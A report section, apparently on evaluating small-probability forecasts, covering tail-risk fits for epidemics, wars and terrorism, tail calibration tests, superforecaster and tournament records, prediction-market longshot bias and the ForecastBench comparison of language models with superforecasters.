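Cirillo and Taleb applied the threshold method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that killed at least 1,000 people. The average death toll was 4.9 million but the median was only 76,000, a sign of a heavy tail. From the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, they estimated a shape parameter of 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. Under this fit, an epidemic that passes 200,000 deaths has a 4.8 percent chance of passing 100 million. This is consistent with the record, since one of the 25, the Black Death, passed 100 million. If the scale is unchanged, lowering the shape parameter by one standard error reduces the chance to 1.6 percent, and raising it by one standard error increases the chance to 8.8 percent.

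A shape of 1 or more implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the data before fitting the curve. With L as the smallest death toll considered and H as the world population, 7.7 billion, they replaced each death toll Y with:

φ(Y) = L − H ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

This transformation hardly changes death tolls far below H but sends those near H toward infinity, where the formula applies. Converting the results back gives a finite average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the record. The recorded average is lower because the worst epidemics that the curve allows haven't happened.

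Ancient death tolls are often guesses, so Cirillo and Taleb also refitted the curve to 10,000 copies of the data, changing every figure at random by up to 20 percent. The shape parameter stayed above 1 every time, and its standard deviation across the copies was only 0.10. This suggests that errors in the records have little effect on the estimate, but its standard error is still 0.52 because the data include only 25 large epidemics.

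*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) studies 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law equivalent to a shape parameter of about 1.9. Assuming that wars keep starting at the historical rate, Clauset puts the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War at 43 percent over 100 years, or about 0.6 percent a year. His stated uncertainty of one percentage point on the 100-year figure is far too narrow to include doubt about the tail. A rough calculation from his fitted curve gives 37 percent, and moving the exponent by its stated error in either direction changes that to 23 or 55 percent.

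In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) handled this uncertainty more fully. They estimated how likely an attack as deadly as the one in New York on September 11, 2001 had been between 1968 and 2007. They removed that attack from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks, fitted several tail models to the rest, and refitted each to 10,000 random resamplings of the data.

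| Assumed tail | Chance of such an attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law above 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Statistical tests could not distinguish between the three kinds of tail, so the reasonable range is 6 to 67 percent. Under the log-normal tail, any one deadly attack has about a nine in a million chance of being that large, but the chance of at least one among 13,274 attacks is 11 percent.

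The forecasts for 2012 to 2021 depended at least as much on the assumed number of deadly attacks as on the tail model. With about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of another attack on that scale was 19 to 46 percent, depending on the tail model. With 400 a year it was 4 to 12 percent, and with 10,000 a year it was 64 to 94 percent. Extreme value theory cannot be used to choose among these attack rates.

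### Changing conditions and short records

All these estimates assume that the future will resemble the past in some respect. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects that history alone is a poor guide to rare human acts. A forecaster relying on past cases in 1864 would have expected no American president to be killed in office over the next 40 years, but assassins killed three. The discussion also notes that terrorist attacks cluster, and recommends models in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of more.

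Extreme value estimates can account for changing conditions by letting the frequency of events vary over time. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) does this for epidemics, with intensity measured as deaths per year as a share of world population. It uses 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 to estimate a tail with a fixed shape parameter of 1.40, but lets the number of epidemics per year change. Under this model, an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu could be expected every 91 years around 1918 but only every 400 years today. A standard model with constant conditions gives 235 years for both periods. If new diseases emerged three times as often as now, the 400-year interval would fall to 127 years.

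Their 95 percent interval for today's figure, 332 to 489 years, accounts only for possible errors in the historical records. Including the sampling error in the shape parameter, by the rule given earlier, would widen it to roughly under 200 to more than 1,000 years. The data also exclude epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments ended, so the estimate may overstate the risk in a world with modern medicine.

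A change in the risk of rare events can take a very long time to detect. Clauset counted one large war (at least 26,625 battle deaths) every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939, but one every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. When he simulated history with constant conditions, 62 percent of runs included a period at least as peaceful as the later one. The lower rate would have to last about another 100 years to be distinguishable from luck. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, also found no clear trend in the timing of the largest conflicts over 2,000 years. The risk may still have halved, since a change of that size would not yet be detectable from the number of wars.

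Short records also make it hard to tell which type of tail a distribution has. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) reanalysed the epidemic data and found that tails thinner than a power law could explain them equally well. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), he fits the data with a log-normal and with a power law above 33,000 deaths, and the two curves nearly coincide over the recorded range. But the power law gives an epidemic of the kind in the data set about a 1.7 percent chance of killing a billion people, while the log-normal gives about 0.25 percent and Cirillo and Taleb's curve roughly 0.4 percent. A forecast from these data would have to cover at least this sevenfold range, before any allowance for medicine, travel or engineered pathogens.

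### Whether the largest events have their own causes

Another objection is that the worst disasters may follow a different distribution from smaller ones. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, calls such events "dragon-kings" and attributes them to identifiable, self-amplifying processes. In a financial bubble, for example, investors borrow to buy because others are buying, which makes the market increasingly fragile. He finds that the largest market losses, when added up over a whole run of falls instead of day by day, do not fit the distribution of smaller losses. If he is right, a curve fitted to smaller events will usually underestimate the probability of the largest ones, and forecasters would do better to watch for warning signs such as accelerating growth.

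*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) offers some support for the idea that a separate mechanism produces the largest events. It fitted a power law to 168 disease outbreaks since 1960 that each killed more than 300 people, and a test for a single outlier gave a p-value of 0.002. The data set leaves out most pandemics but includes the 2009 swine flu, so the result may partly reflect how the researchers chose the events. Clauset and Woodard reached the opposite conclusion about terrorism. The September 11 attack killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest, but the tail of smaller attacks made an event of that size reasonably likely. A separate mechanism is therefore not needed to explain the attack, though the intervals are too wide to rule one out.

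Sornette also reports that his group warned in advance of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares. Judging the method by these successes alone would repeat the forecaster's dilemma, because it ignores any false alarms. Still, if warning signs exist, a language model given current news could in principle use them, unlike a curve fitted to past death tolls.

### Checking the tail of a forecast

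Extreme value theory also suggests a way to test other people's forecasts. Allen and colleagues call a forecaster tail calibrated if, for high thresholds, outcomes exceed the threshold as often as the forecasts imply and, when they do, by about as much as the forecasts imply.

To check how often, the evaluator divides the number of outcomes above the threshold t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. The result, called the occurrence ratio, should be close to 1. To check by how much, the evaluator calculates where each outcome y above the threshold fell within the part of its forecast that lay above t. If F(y) is the forecast probability of an outcome of at most y, this position is:

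z = [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

If the forecasts are right, the values of z should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A diagnostic plot combines both checks. For each u between 0 and 1, it shows:

R(u) = (number of outcomes above t with z ≤ u) / (sum of forecast probabilities of exceeding t)

A tail-calibrated forecaster's curve lies close to the diagonal. Suppose 10,000 forecasts each give a 1 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. If 100 outcomes exceed it, as expected, the curve ends at 1. But if 30 of those 100 have z above 0.9, where only 10 are expected, the curve's height at z = 0.9 is 0.7 instead of 0.9. The curve falls below the diagonal because the forecast tail is too thin. If 200 outcomes exceed the threshold, by amounts distributed as forecast, the curve is a straight line that ends at 2.

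A forecaster who gave every disaster a hundredth of its true probability could pass a test that checks only the size of the excesses, as long as the tail had the right shape. Even the full test, like other calibration checks, can't rule out a forecaster who issues the same long-run distribution every day. Allen and colleagues suggest applying the test separately to groups of cases that differ in what was known beforehand, such as the season.

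The method was tested on 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. Two statistical corrections of a standard weather model looked well calibrated overall. One assumed that rainfall follows a logistic distribution, which has a thin tail, and the other used the generalised extreme value distribution. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1 percent better, so an evaluator using only that score would have picked it. On the diagnostic plot, however, its tail was clearly too thin, while the extreme value version stayed near the diagonal at thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres. In formal tests at 15 millimetres, the extreme value version passed on the size of the excesses (p = 0.83) but narrowly failed on their frequency (p = 0.04). At the lower thresholds it failed on size. The tests probably exaggerate the evidence against it, because they treated all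 forecasts as independent even though neighbouring stations share the same storms.

### Training a model to get the tail right

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, built the check into training. They forecast wind speeds at 124 British weather stations three days ahead and defined an extreme as more than 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5 percent of observations exceed. They normally trained their models to minimise the CRPS. In some versions they added a penalty for tail miscalibration, based on the average gap between a curve like the one above and the diagonal, and in others they added a threshold-weighted CRPS. The table gives the change in each kind of error on later data, relative to training on the CRPS alone.

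| Model | Added term | Tail calibration error | Overall calibration error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
| Linear | Weighted score | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
| Neural network | Weighted score | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −57% | +42% | +1.0% |
| Generative network | Weighted score | −49% | −1% | +0.2% |

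The weighted score was the safer choice because it roughly halved the tail error in all three models with little harm to performance elsewhere. The 187 percent increase in the linear model's overall calibration error matters less because that error was small to begin with. Improving overall calibration was not a substitute, since the neural network's tail error rose by 59 percent when the researchers penalised overall miscalibration.

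They also trained the neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The versions had nearly the same CRPS and similar overall calibration, but some had reasonable tails and others had very poor ones. Good results on ordinary cases therefore did not guarantee good results on extreme ones, even among models with the same design.

### Applying the tests to language models

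Both studies tested weather models, not language models. The same checks would work on a language model's numerical forecasts if they gave enough detail about the tail, but the percentiles that Merrill and colleagues collected stop too low. The evaluator would have to set a high threshold for each question in advance, such as the 99th percentile of past values, and ask for the probability of exceeding it. The evaluator would also need a forecast of how large the outcome would be if it did exceed the threshold, for example a median and a 90th percentile. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about half of the outcomes above the threshold should exceed their forecast median, and about a tenth should exceed their forecast 90th percentile.

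The thresholds can differ between questions, so one test could combine rainfall, share prices and hospital admissions, but it would still need a great many questions. If 10,000 independent questions each had a 1 percent chance of an outcome above the threshold, about 100 outcomes would exceed their thresholds. That is enough to measure the occurrence ratio to within about 20 percent, but only about ten outcomes would fall in the top tenth of the tail. A test of this size is feasible for quantities that someone records every day, but not for pandemics.

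For pandemics, an evaluator can at least compare the tail implied by a model's answers with the tail of the historical record. In Cirillo and Taleb's fit, an epidemic is about four times less likely to exceed 100 million deaths than 10 million, and changing the shape parameter by one standard error moves this factor to about three or eight. If a language model gives both a probability of 1 percent, its answers miss a real difference in risk. If it makes the larger epidemic 1,000 times less likely, its answers imply a far thinner tail than the record suggests, which would need a good justification, such as better vaccines.

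## How well people have judged small probabilities

The historical record and the record of human forecasters, especially superforecasters, are two standards for judging a model's small probabilities. The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The team used the term for the most accurate 2 percent of forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

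### Superforecasters below 5 percent

On ordinary political questions, exact numbers were more accurate than rough ones. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 of the project's forecasts and found that replacing the numbers with coarse categories, like those behind phrases such as "very unlikely", made them less accurate. Tetlock and Gardner (2015), in *Superforecasting*, report that superforecasters lost accuracy even when researchers rounded their numbers to the nearest 5 percent. That rounding turns 2 percent into zero, but also 52 percent into 50, and both changes worsen a correct forecaster's expected Brier score by the same 0.0004. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether the distinctions near zero were worth making.

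The evidence on rare events is also weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. Many people answered each question and often revised their answers, but the project had only about 500 questions, each with a single outcome. Suppose superforecasters had given 1 percent to all 500 and none of the events had happened. That would have ruled out true rates above 0.6 percent (three divided by 500), but no lower rates. Only some of the questions were that unlikely, so the actual evidence is weaker still. Forecasters also entered only whole percentages. The project gives good reason to trust superforecasters on ordinary questions and some reason to trust their estimates of a few percent, but it cannot show whether events they would give a 0.1 percent chance happen once in 1,000 times.

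"We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains," Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Newer comparisons do little to solve this problem, because they judge language models against a 2024 superforecaster baseline that Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes as a one-time measurement of individuals working largely alone.

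In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Expert knowledge can therefore help forecasters with some rare events, but they may not know in advance which ones.

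### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts directly about unprecedented disasters. Most of the experts specialised in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, which later mixed superforecasters with experts. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive written arguments.

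The organisers could not pay participants for being right about 2100, so they rewarded them for predicting what other participants would forecast. This method, called reciprocal scoring, encourages people to think carefully about which arguments others will find convincing, but it also rewards agreement with the crowd, which may be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the people who did best at it gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

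The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10 percent of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

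The institute reports that the gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war. For extinction, the gap is 2.6 points for AI and less than half a point for nuclear war, but in both cases the experts' figure is between seven and eight times the other group's. People who gave a high probability to one kind of disaster also tended to give high probabilities to the others, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is in general.

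The experts may not represent their fields. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement with a long-standing interest in human extinction. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually worried or unusually open to unconventional ideas.

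Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. Some blamed slow discussions and hasty contributions, so the institute tried again with 22 people chosen for their opposing views on AI. The worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, the participants understood each other's arguments well but had hardly changed their estimates, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. The groups also said how they would revise their forecasts if particular events happened by 2030. Learning whether even the most informative of these events had happened would close only about one point of the 25-point gap on average.

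The two groups were much closer on longer-term questions. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, over the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. Much of the 250-fold difference in the risk they forecast by 2100 was therefore about timing. Evidence from the next few years can do little to settle that disagreement, because a sceptic who expects trouble in 2300 and a worried forecaster who expects it in 2070 may make similar predictions for 2030.

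### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed members of the public and found that the format of a question could change the answer far more than any argument had. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction at 5 percent when asked for a percentage, but at one in 15 million when asked for odds of the form "1 in X". These answers differ by a factor of 750,000, and so would expected-loss calculations based on them.

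The wording may not explain the whole gap, because the odds version also gave examples of very improbable events. Those examples may have lowered the answers, just as a scale from 0 to 100 may raise them. One reader of the institute's announcement proposed separating the two explanations by giving the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003 percent for being killed by lightning, and common examples as odds, such as one in two for a coin landing tails. If the gap closed or reversed, the examples would be the cause.

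A member of the institute's staff thought the tournament's participants were less vulnerable to this effect, since experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If switching to odds had lowered the superforecasters' figures by a factor of ten, the change would have been larger than their disagreement with the experts about AI. The tournament did not test whether switching to odds changed participants' answers. Because the way a question is asked can affect the answer, a comparison between people and language models is hard to interpret unless both receive the same question in the same format, with the same examples.

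### The first questions to resolve

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of these concerned AI, and both groups underestimated how well AI would do. Three of the four outcomes were scores on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY), and the fourth was a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to each outcome.

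| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Only the Olympiad forecast, at 2.3 percent, was for a rare event as this report uses the term. The experts were more accurate on all four questions, but they too had given each outcome less than a 50 percent chance.

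Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The clearest case is removing carbon dioxide directly from the air. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes in 2024 and the median expert expected 600,000, but the actual figure was 10,000. Experts who expect fast progress in every field will do badly on questions like this one, even though they do well on AI.

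Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Over a few years, a formula that treats rare events as impossible can get a good Brier score, for the reasons given earlier, but that does not make it safe to use for forecasting pandemics.

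The institute also could not use the early results to decide whom to believe about 2100, because accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. The results therefore don't show whether the people who put the probability of extinction by AI at 0.38 percent or those who put it at 3 percent had the better judgment.

### The Millennium Problem forecasts

In 2026, AI solved a Millennium Problem, which Alexander recalled a forecast giving a 5 percent chance. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one since the prizes began in 2000.

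On September 8, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe the flow of fluids (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The solution relies on a specially designed outside force acting on the fluid. *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026) reports that critics called this a loophole. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. That criticism does not apply to their proof, and a computer has checked every step.

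Almost everyone expected AI to take longer to solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers from December 2024 in which the median date was about 2054. Todd himself had given a 7 percent chance of this happening by the end of 2027. On Metaculus, the median forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still around 2035 just before the announcement, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that many users had not updated their forecasts.

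Whether a forecast was wrong can depend on how the question was worded. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. A solution counted only if the Clay Institute recognised it, which the institute does only after the solution has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who noticed this rule, gave 2 percent for 2027 and 40 percent for 2030. His 2 percent may still prove right, even though the solutions came early. As Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports, no one has claimed a prize for the new solutions, and OpenAI said it would not seek one. Another question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating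 independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), required the AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The Riemann proof might not meet the first condition, because Alpöge guided the AI.

Mayland's answer also shows that a superforecaster may not mean a small number exactly. He called the chance of a 2027 resolution "negligible" and said he had almost ruled it out, yet he wrote 2 percent. If he believed the chance was 0.1 percent, writing 2 percent added only 0.00036 to his Brier penalty on average, so he had little reason to be more exact. Language models trained on human forecasts, or compared with them, may inherit this habit of writing 1 or 2 percent for anything very unlikely.

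### How much a surprise counts against a forecaster

A single surprise can be evidence for a rival forecast. The strength of that evidence is usually measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability another gave it. Suppose a rival to the 5 percent forecast had given AI a 30 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026. When AI solved one, the ratio was 30/5, or 6 to 1 in the rival's favour. If AI had not solved one that year, the ratio would have been 95/70, or about 1.4 to 1 in favour of the 5 percent forecast.

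The ratio shows how far to revise an earlier opinion. Someone who had thought the 5 percent forecast nine times as likely to be right as the rival's should still have preferred it after the event, but only by 9 to 6. Even if the rival had been certain of success, the ratio would have been only 20 to 1 in the rival's favor.

For independent questions, the ratios multiply. The table compares a forecaster who gives 5 percent to every event with one who gives 30 percent.

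| Questions | Events that happen | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 to 1 for 30% |
| 10 | 3 | 25 to 1 for 30% |
| 20 | 3 | 1.2 to 1 for 30% |
| 20 | 1 | 55 to 1 for 5% |

Three surprises in 10 questions are strong evidence against the 5 percent forecaster, while three in 20 leave the comparison almost even. It takes about six events that don't happen to offset one that does, so forecasts that turned out well also count, though they are easily forgotten. For example, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question that clearthis and Caracoa put to Metaculus users, covered the period before July 2025. The median answer was 1 percent, and no AI system solved one in that period.

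For the four AI questions in the tournament, multiplying the ratios in the earlier table gives 65 to 1 in favour of the experts over the superforecasters. That would be strong evidence if the questions were independent, but the speed of AI progress since 2022 influenced all four. If one outcome made the others nearly certain, the evidence would be closer to 2 or 4 to 1. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann questions are not independent either, because both problems were solved through the same rapid improvement in AI mathematics.

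Todd comes closer to a fair count because he scored his own formal forecasts as a group. Three outcomes fell within his stated ranges, and two came much faster than he had expected. Alone, this is weak evidence, since two misses would be in the same direction half the time by chance. But other forecasters also underestimated the pace of progress on the same tests, superforecasters most of all. Todd also lists forecasts that held up, such as small effects on employment and economic growth. The record supports raising low forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but not every low forecast about AI or about other subjects.

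A single event can hurt a forecaster's score much more if the forecast probability was very small. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Claude gave a 0.05 percent chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". If a proof was equally likely at any time, the Metaculus median of about 2035 implies around 0.8 percent for 40 days. When the proof arrived, the likelihood ratio was about 17 to 1 against Claude relative to the Metaculus forecast, which was also far too late. According to Mowshowitz, Claude's biggest error was to ignore the fact that being asked the question was evidence. People seldom ask about a proof in a particular 40-day window unless something has happened.

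### Long shots in prediction markets

Evaluators often compare language models with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 5 cents suggests a probability of about 5 percent. However, low-priced contracts are overpriced on average. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias, a term from horse racing, where gamblers bet too much on horses with little chance and too little on favourites.

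*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) found the bias in more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, an American exchange. Buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost over 60 percent of their money on average. At 5 cents, a loss of that size means the event happens about 2 percent of the time. *The Microstructure of Wealth Transfer in Prediction Markets* (Becker, 2026) studied 72 million Kalshi trades and found a weaker bias at 5 cents, where contracts paid out 4.2 percent of the time. At 1 cent, people who accepted an existing offer won only 0.43 percent of the time. The studies probably differ at 5 cents because counting trades gives more weight to heavily traded contracts, whose prices tend to be more accurate.

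Some buyers enjoy a small chance of a large win, and others overestimate that chance. Better-informed traders can correct the price by betting against them, but the reward is small. Suppose an event has a 1 percent chance and its contract costs 3 cents. A trader can pay 97 cents for the opposite contract, which is worth 99 cents on average, for a return of about 2 percent. If the money is tied up for a year and a government bond pays 4 percent, the trader would earn more from the bond, unless the exchange pays interest. The problem is worse for disasters several years away. Prices in whole cents are also too coarse to represent a probability of 0.1 percent.

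The bias is an average, so markets can still underprice individual long shots. Mowshowitz reports that a market priced the chance of a solution to P versus NP, another Millennium Problem, before 2028 at 5 percent, then jumped above 50 percent within a week of the Riemann proof. He thinks the old price was too low, the jump was an overreaction, and 16 percent for a verified solution within the next 37 days was too high. A market that moves this far in a week is an unreliable standard for judging a model's forecast on any one question.

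Because of this bias, agreement with market prices is a poor test of a language model's estimates of small probabilities. If a contract costs 5 cents and the event's real chance is 2 percent, a model's estimate of 2 percent will look too low, and an estimate copied from the price will look accurate until someone checks the outcomes. Evaluators can correct prices using past results, but only results from similar contracts, because the bias differs so much between the two Kalshi studies.

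### Probability and the size of the loss

Even perfect answers to yes-or-no questions can leave out much of what a decision-maker needs to know. Nassim Taleb, a longtime critic of risk forecasts that ignore extreme events, and Philip Tetlock, a founder of the Good Judgment Project, made this objection in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). A bet that losses will exceed a threshold pays the same however far losses exceed it, but a government or company bears the whole loss.

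Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 1 percent chance of a cyberattack causing more than $220 billion in damage. If damage above that level follows a power law with a shape parameter of 0.5, the average attack above the threshold costs $440 billion, and the expected loss is $4.4 billion. If the shape parameter is 0.9, the average is $2.2 trillion and the expected loss is $22 billion. Their yes-or-no forecasts can be perfectly calibrated in either case.

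Taleb later went further in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables* (2022), written with Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo. They argued that for events such as pandemics, forecasting tournaments do not measure what matters, and that the possibility of ruin can justify precautions without an accurate forecast. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False dichotomy alert* (2023) that their programme aimed to improve intelligence analysts' probability judgments, which required questions whose answers would soon be known, and had never aimed to estimate the size of extreme losses. They also argued that Taleb's approach relies on unstated probabilities, because a government cannot take extreme precautions against every imaginable disaster and must decide which ones are likely enough to justify them. They conceded that it was unclear how much their methods improve judgments about rare,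 high-impact events.

Tetlock is right that precaution cannot replace probabilities, but Taleb's objection still applies to any forecast with only one threshold. Asking about several thresholds would help, since the answers together describe the tail of the distribution. But each higher threshold has a smaller probability, and the evidence for human skill extends only down to probabilities of about 1 percent.

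The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about two levels of severity. The experts' median forecast was 20 percent for the death of a tenth of humanity and 6 percent for the death of everyone, a drop by a factor of about three. The superforecasters' median fell from 9 to 1 percent, a factor of nine. In Cirillo and Taleb's fit, the probability fell by a factor of about four for a tenfold rise in epidemic deaths. The comparison is loose, because the tournament covered every cause of death and killing the last survivors may be much harder than killing the first tenth. Asking about both levels still showed that the two groups disagreed about how quickly the probability falls as severity rises, as well as about how likely a catastrophe is.

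## What forecasting benchmarks show about low probabilities

The view that language models forecast about as well as the best people rests mainly on two ongoing competitions, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and Metaculus' FutureEval. Both compare AI systems with people by their average scores on a mix of questions, which shows little about skill on rare events. A smaller test, KalshiBench, also counts how often events happened at each level of forecast probability, but its lowest-probability group contains only a few dozen forecasts for most models.

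### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Half are market questions from the forecasting sites Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives examples such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties over four months, and whether the United States would report 10,000 human cases of H5 bird flu before 2026.

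The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and regularly updated data on conflicts, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia pages. One example is whether the Philippines will have more riots over a coming 30-day period than the recent average. In *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), forecasters answer each dataset question for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, but each market question only once.

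The human scores come from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered 200 questions, with an average of eight forecasts per question. Today's models answer different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score, where lower is better, by subtracting an estimate of the question's difficulty. For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose the price is 3 percent and the event doesn't happen. The difficulty is 0.0009, so a forecast of 1 percent scores −0.0008 and a forecast of 10 percent scores 0.0091. If the event happens, the 1 percent forecast scores 0.039 and the 10 percent forecast scores −0.131.

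Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model uses all the forecasts together to estimate how hard each question was and how accurate each forecaster is. This allows comparisons between forecasters who never answered the same question. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered no questions in common, so their comparison depends entirely on other models whose forecasts link the two sets of questions.

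Finally, the institute converts the scores to a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

### The parity dispute

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others). Cassi's system, which searches for news and combines forecasts from several models, became the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

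A high p-value can reflect a small sample as well as a small difference. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the institute's public data, found that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August. The institute acknowledged that its comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December.

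Good Judgment rejected the claim of parity. It sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its main objection is that the institute compares constantly improving systems with people who forecast once, two years earlier. It also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research shows they do better in teams. This is only partly right, because about halfway through the nine-day exercise, according to Karger and colleagues, the organisers let the superforecasters see one another's forecasts and discuss each question. However, the superforecasters could not update their forecasts over the following months, which they would do for a client.

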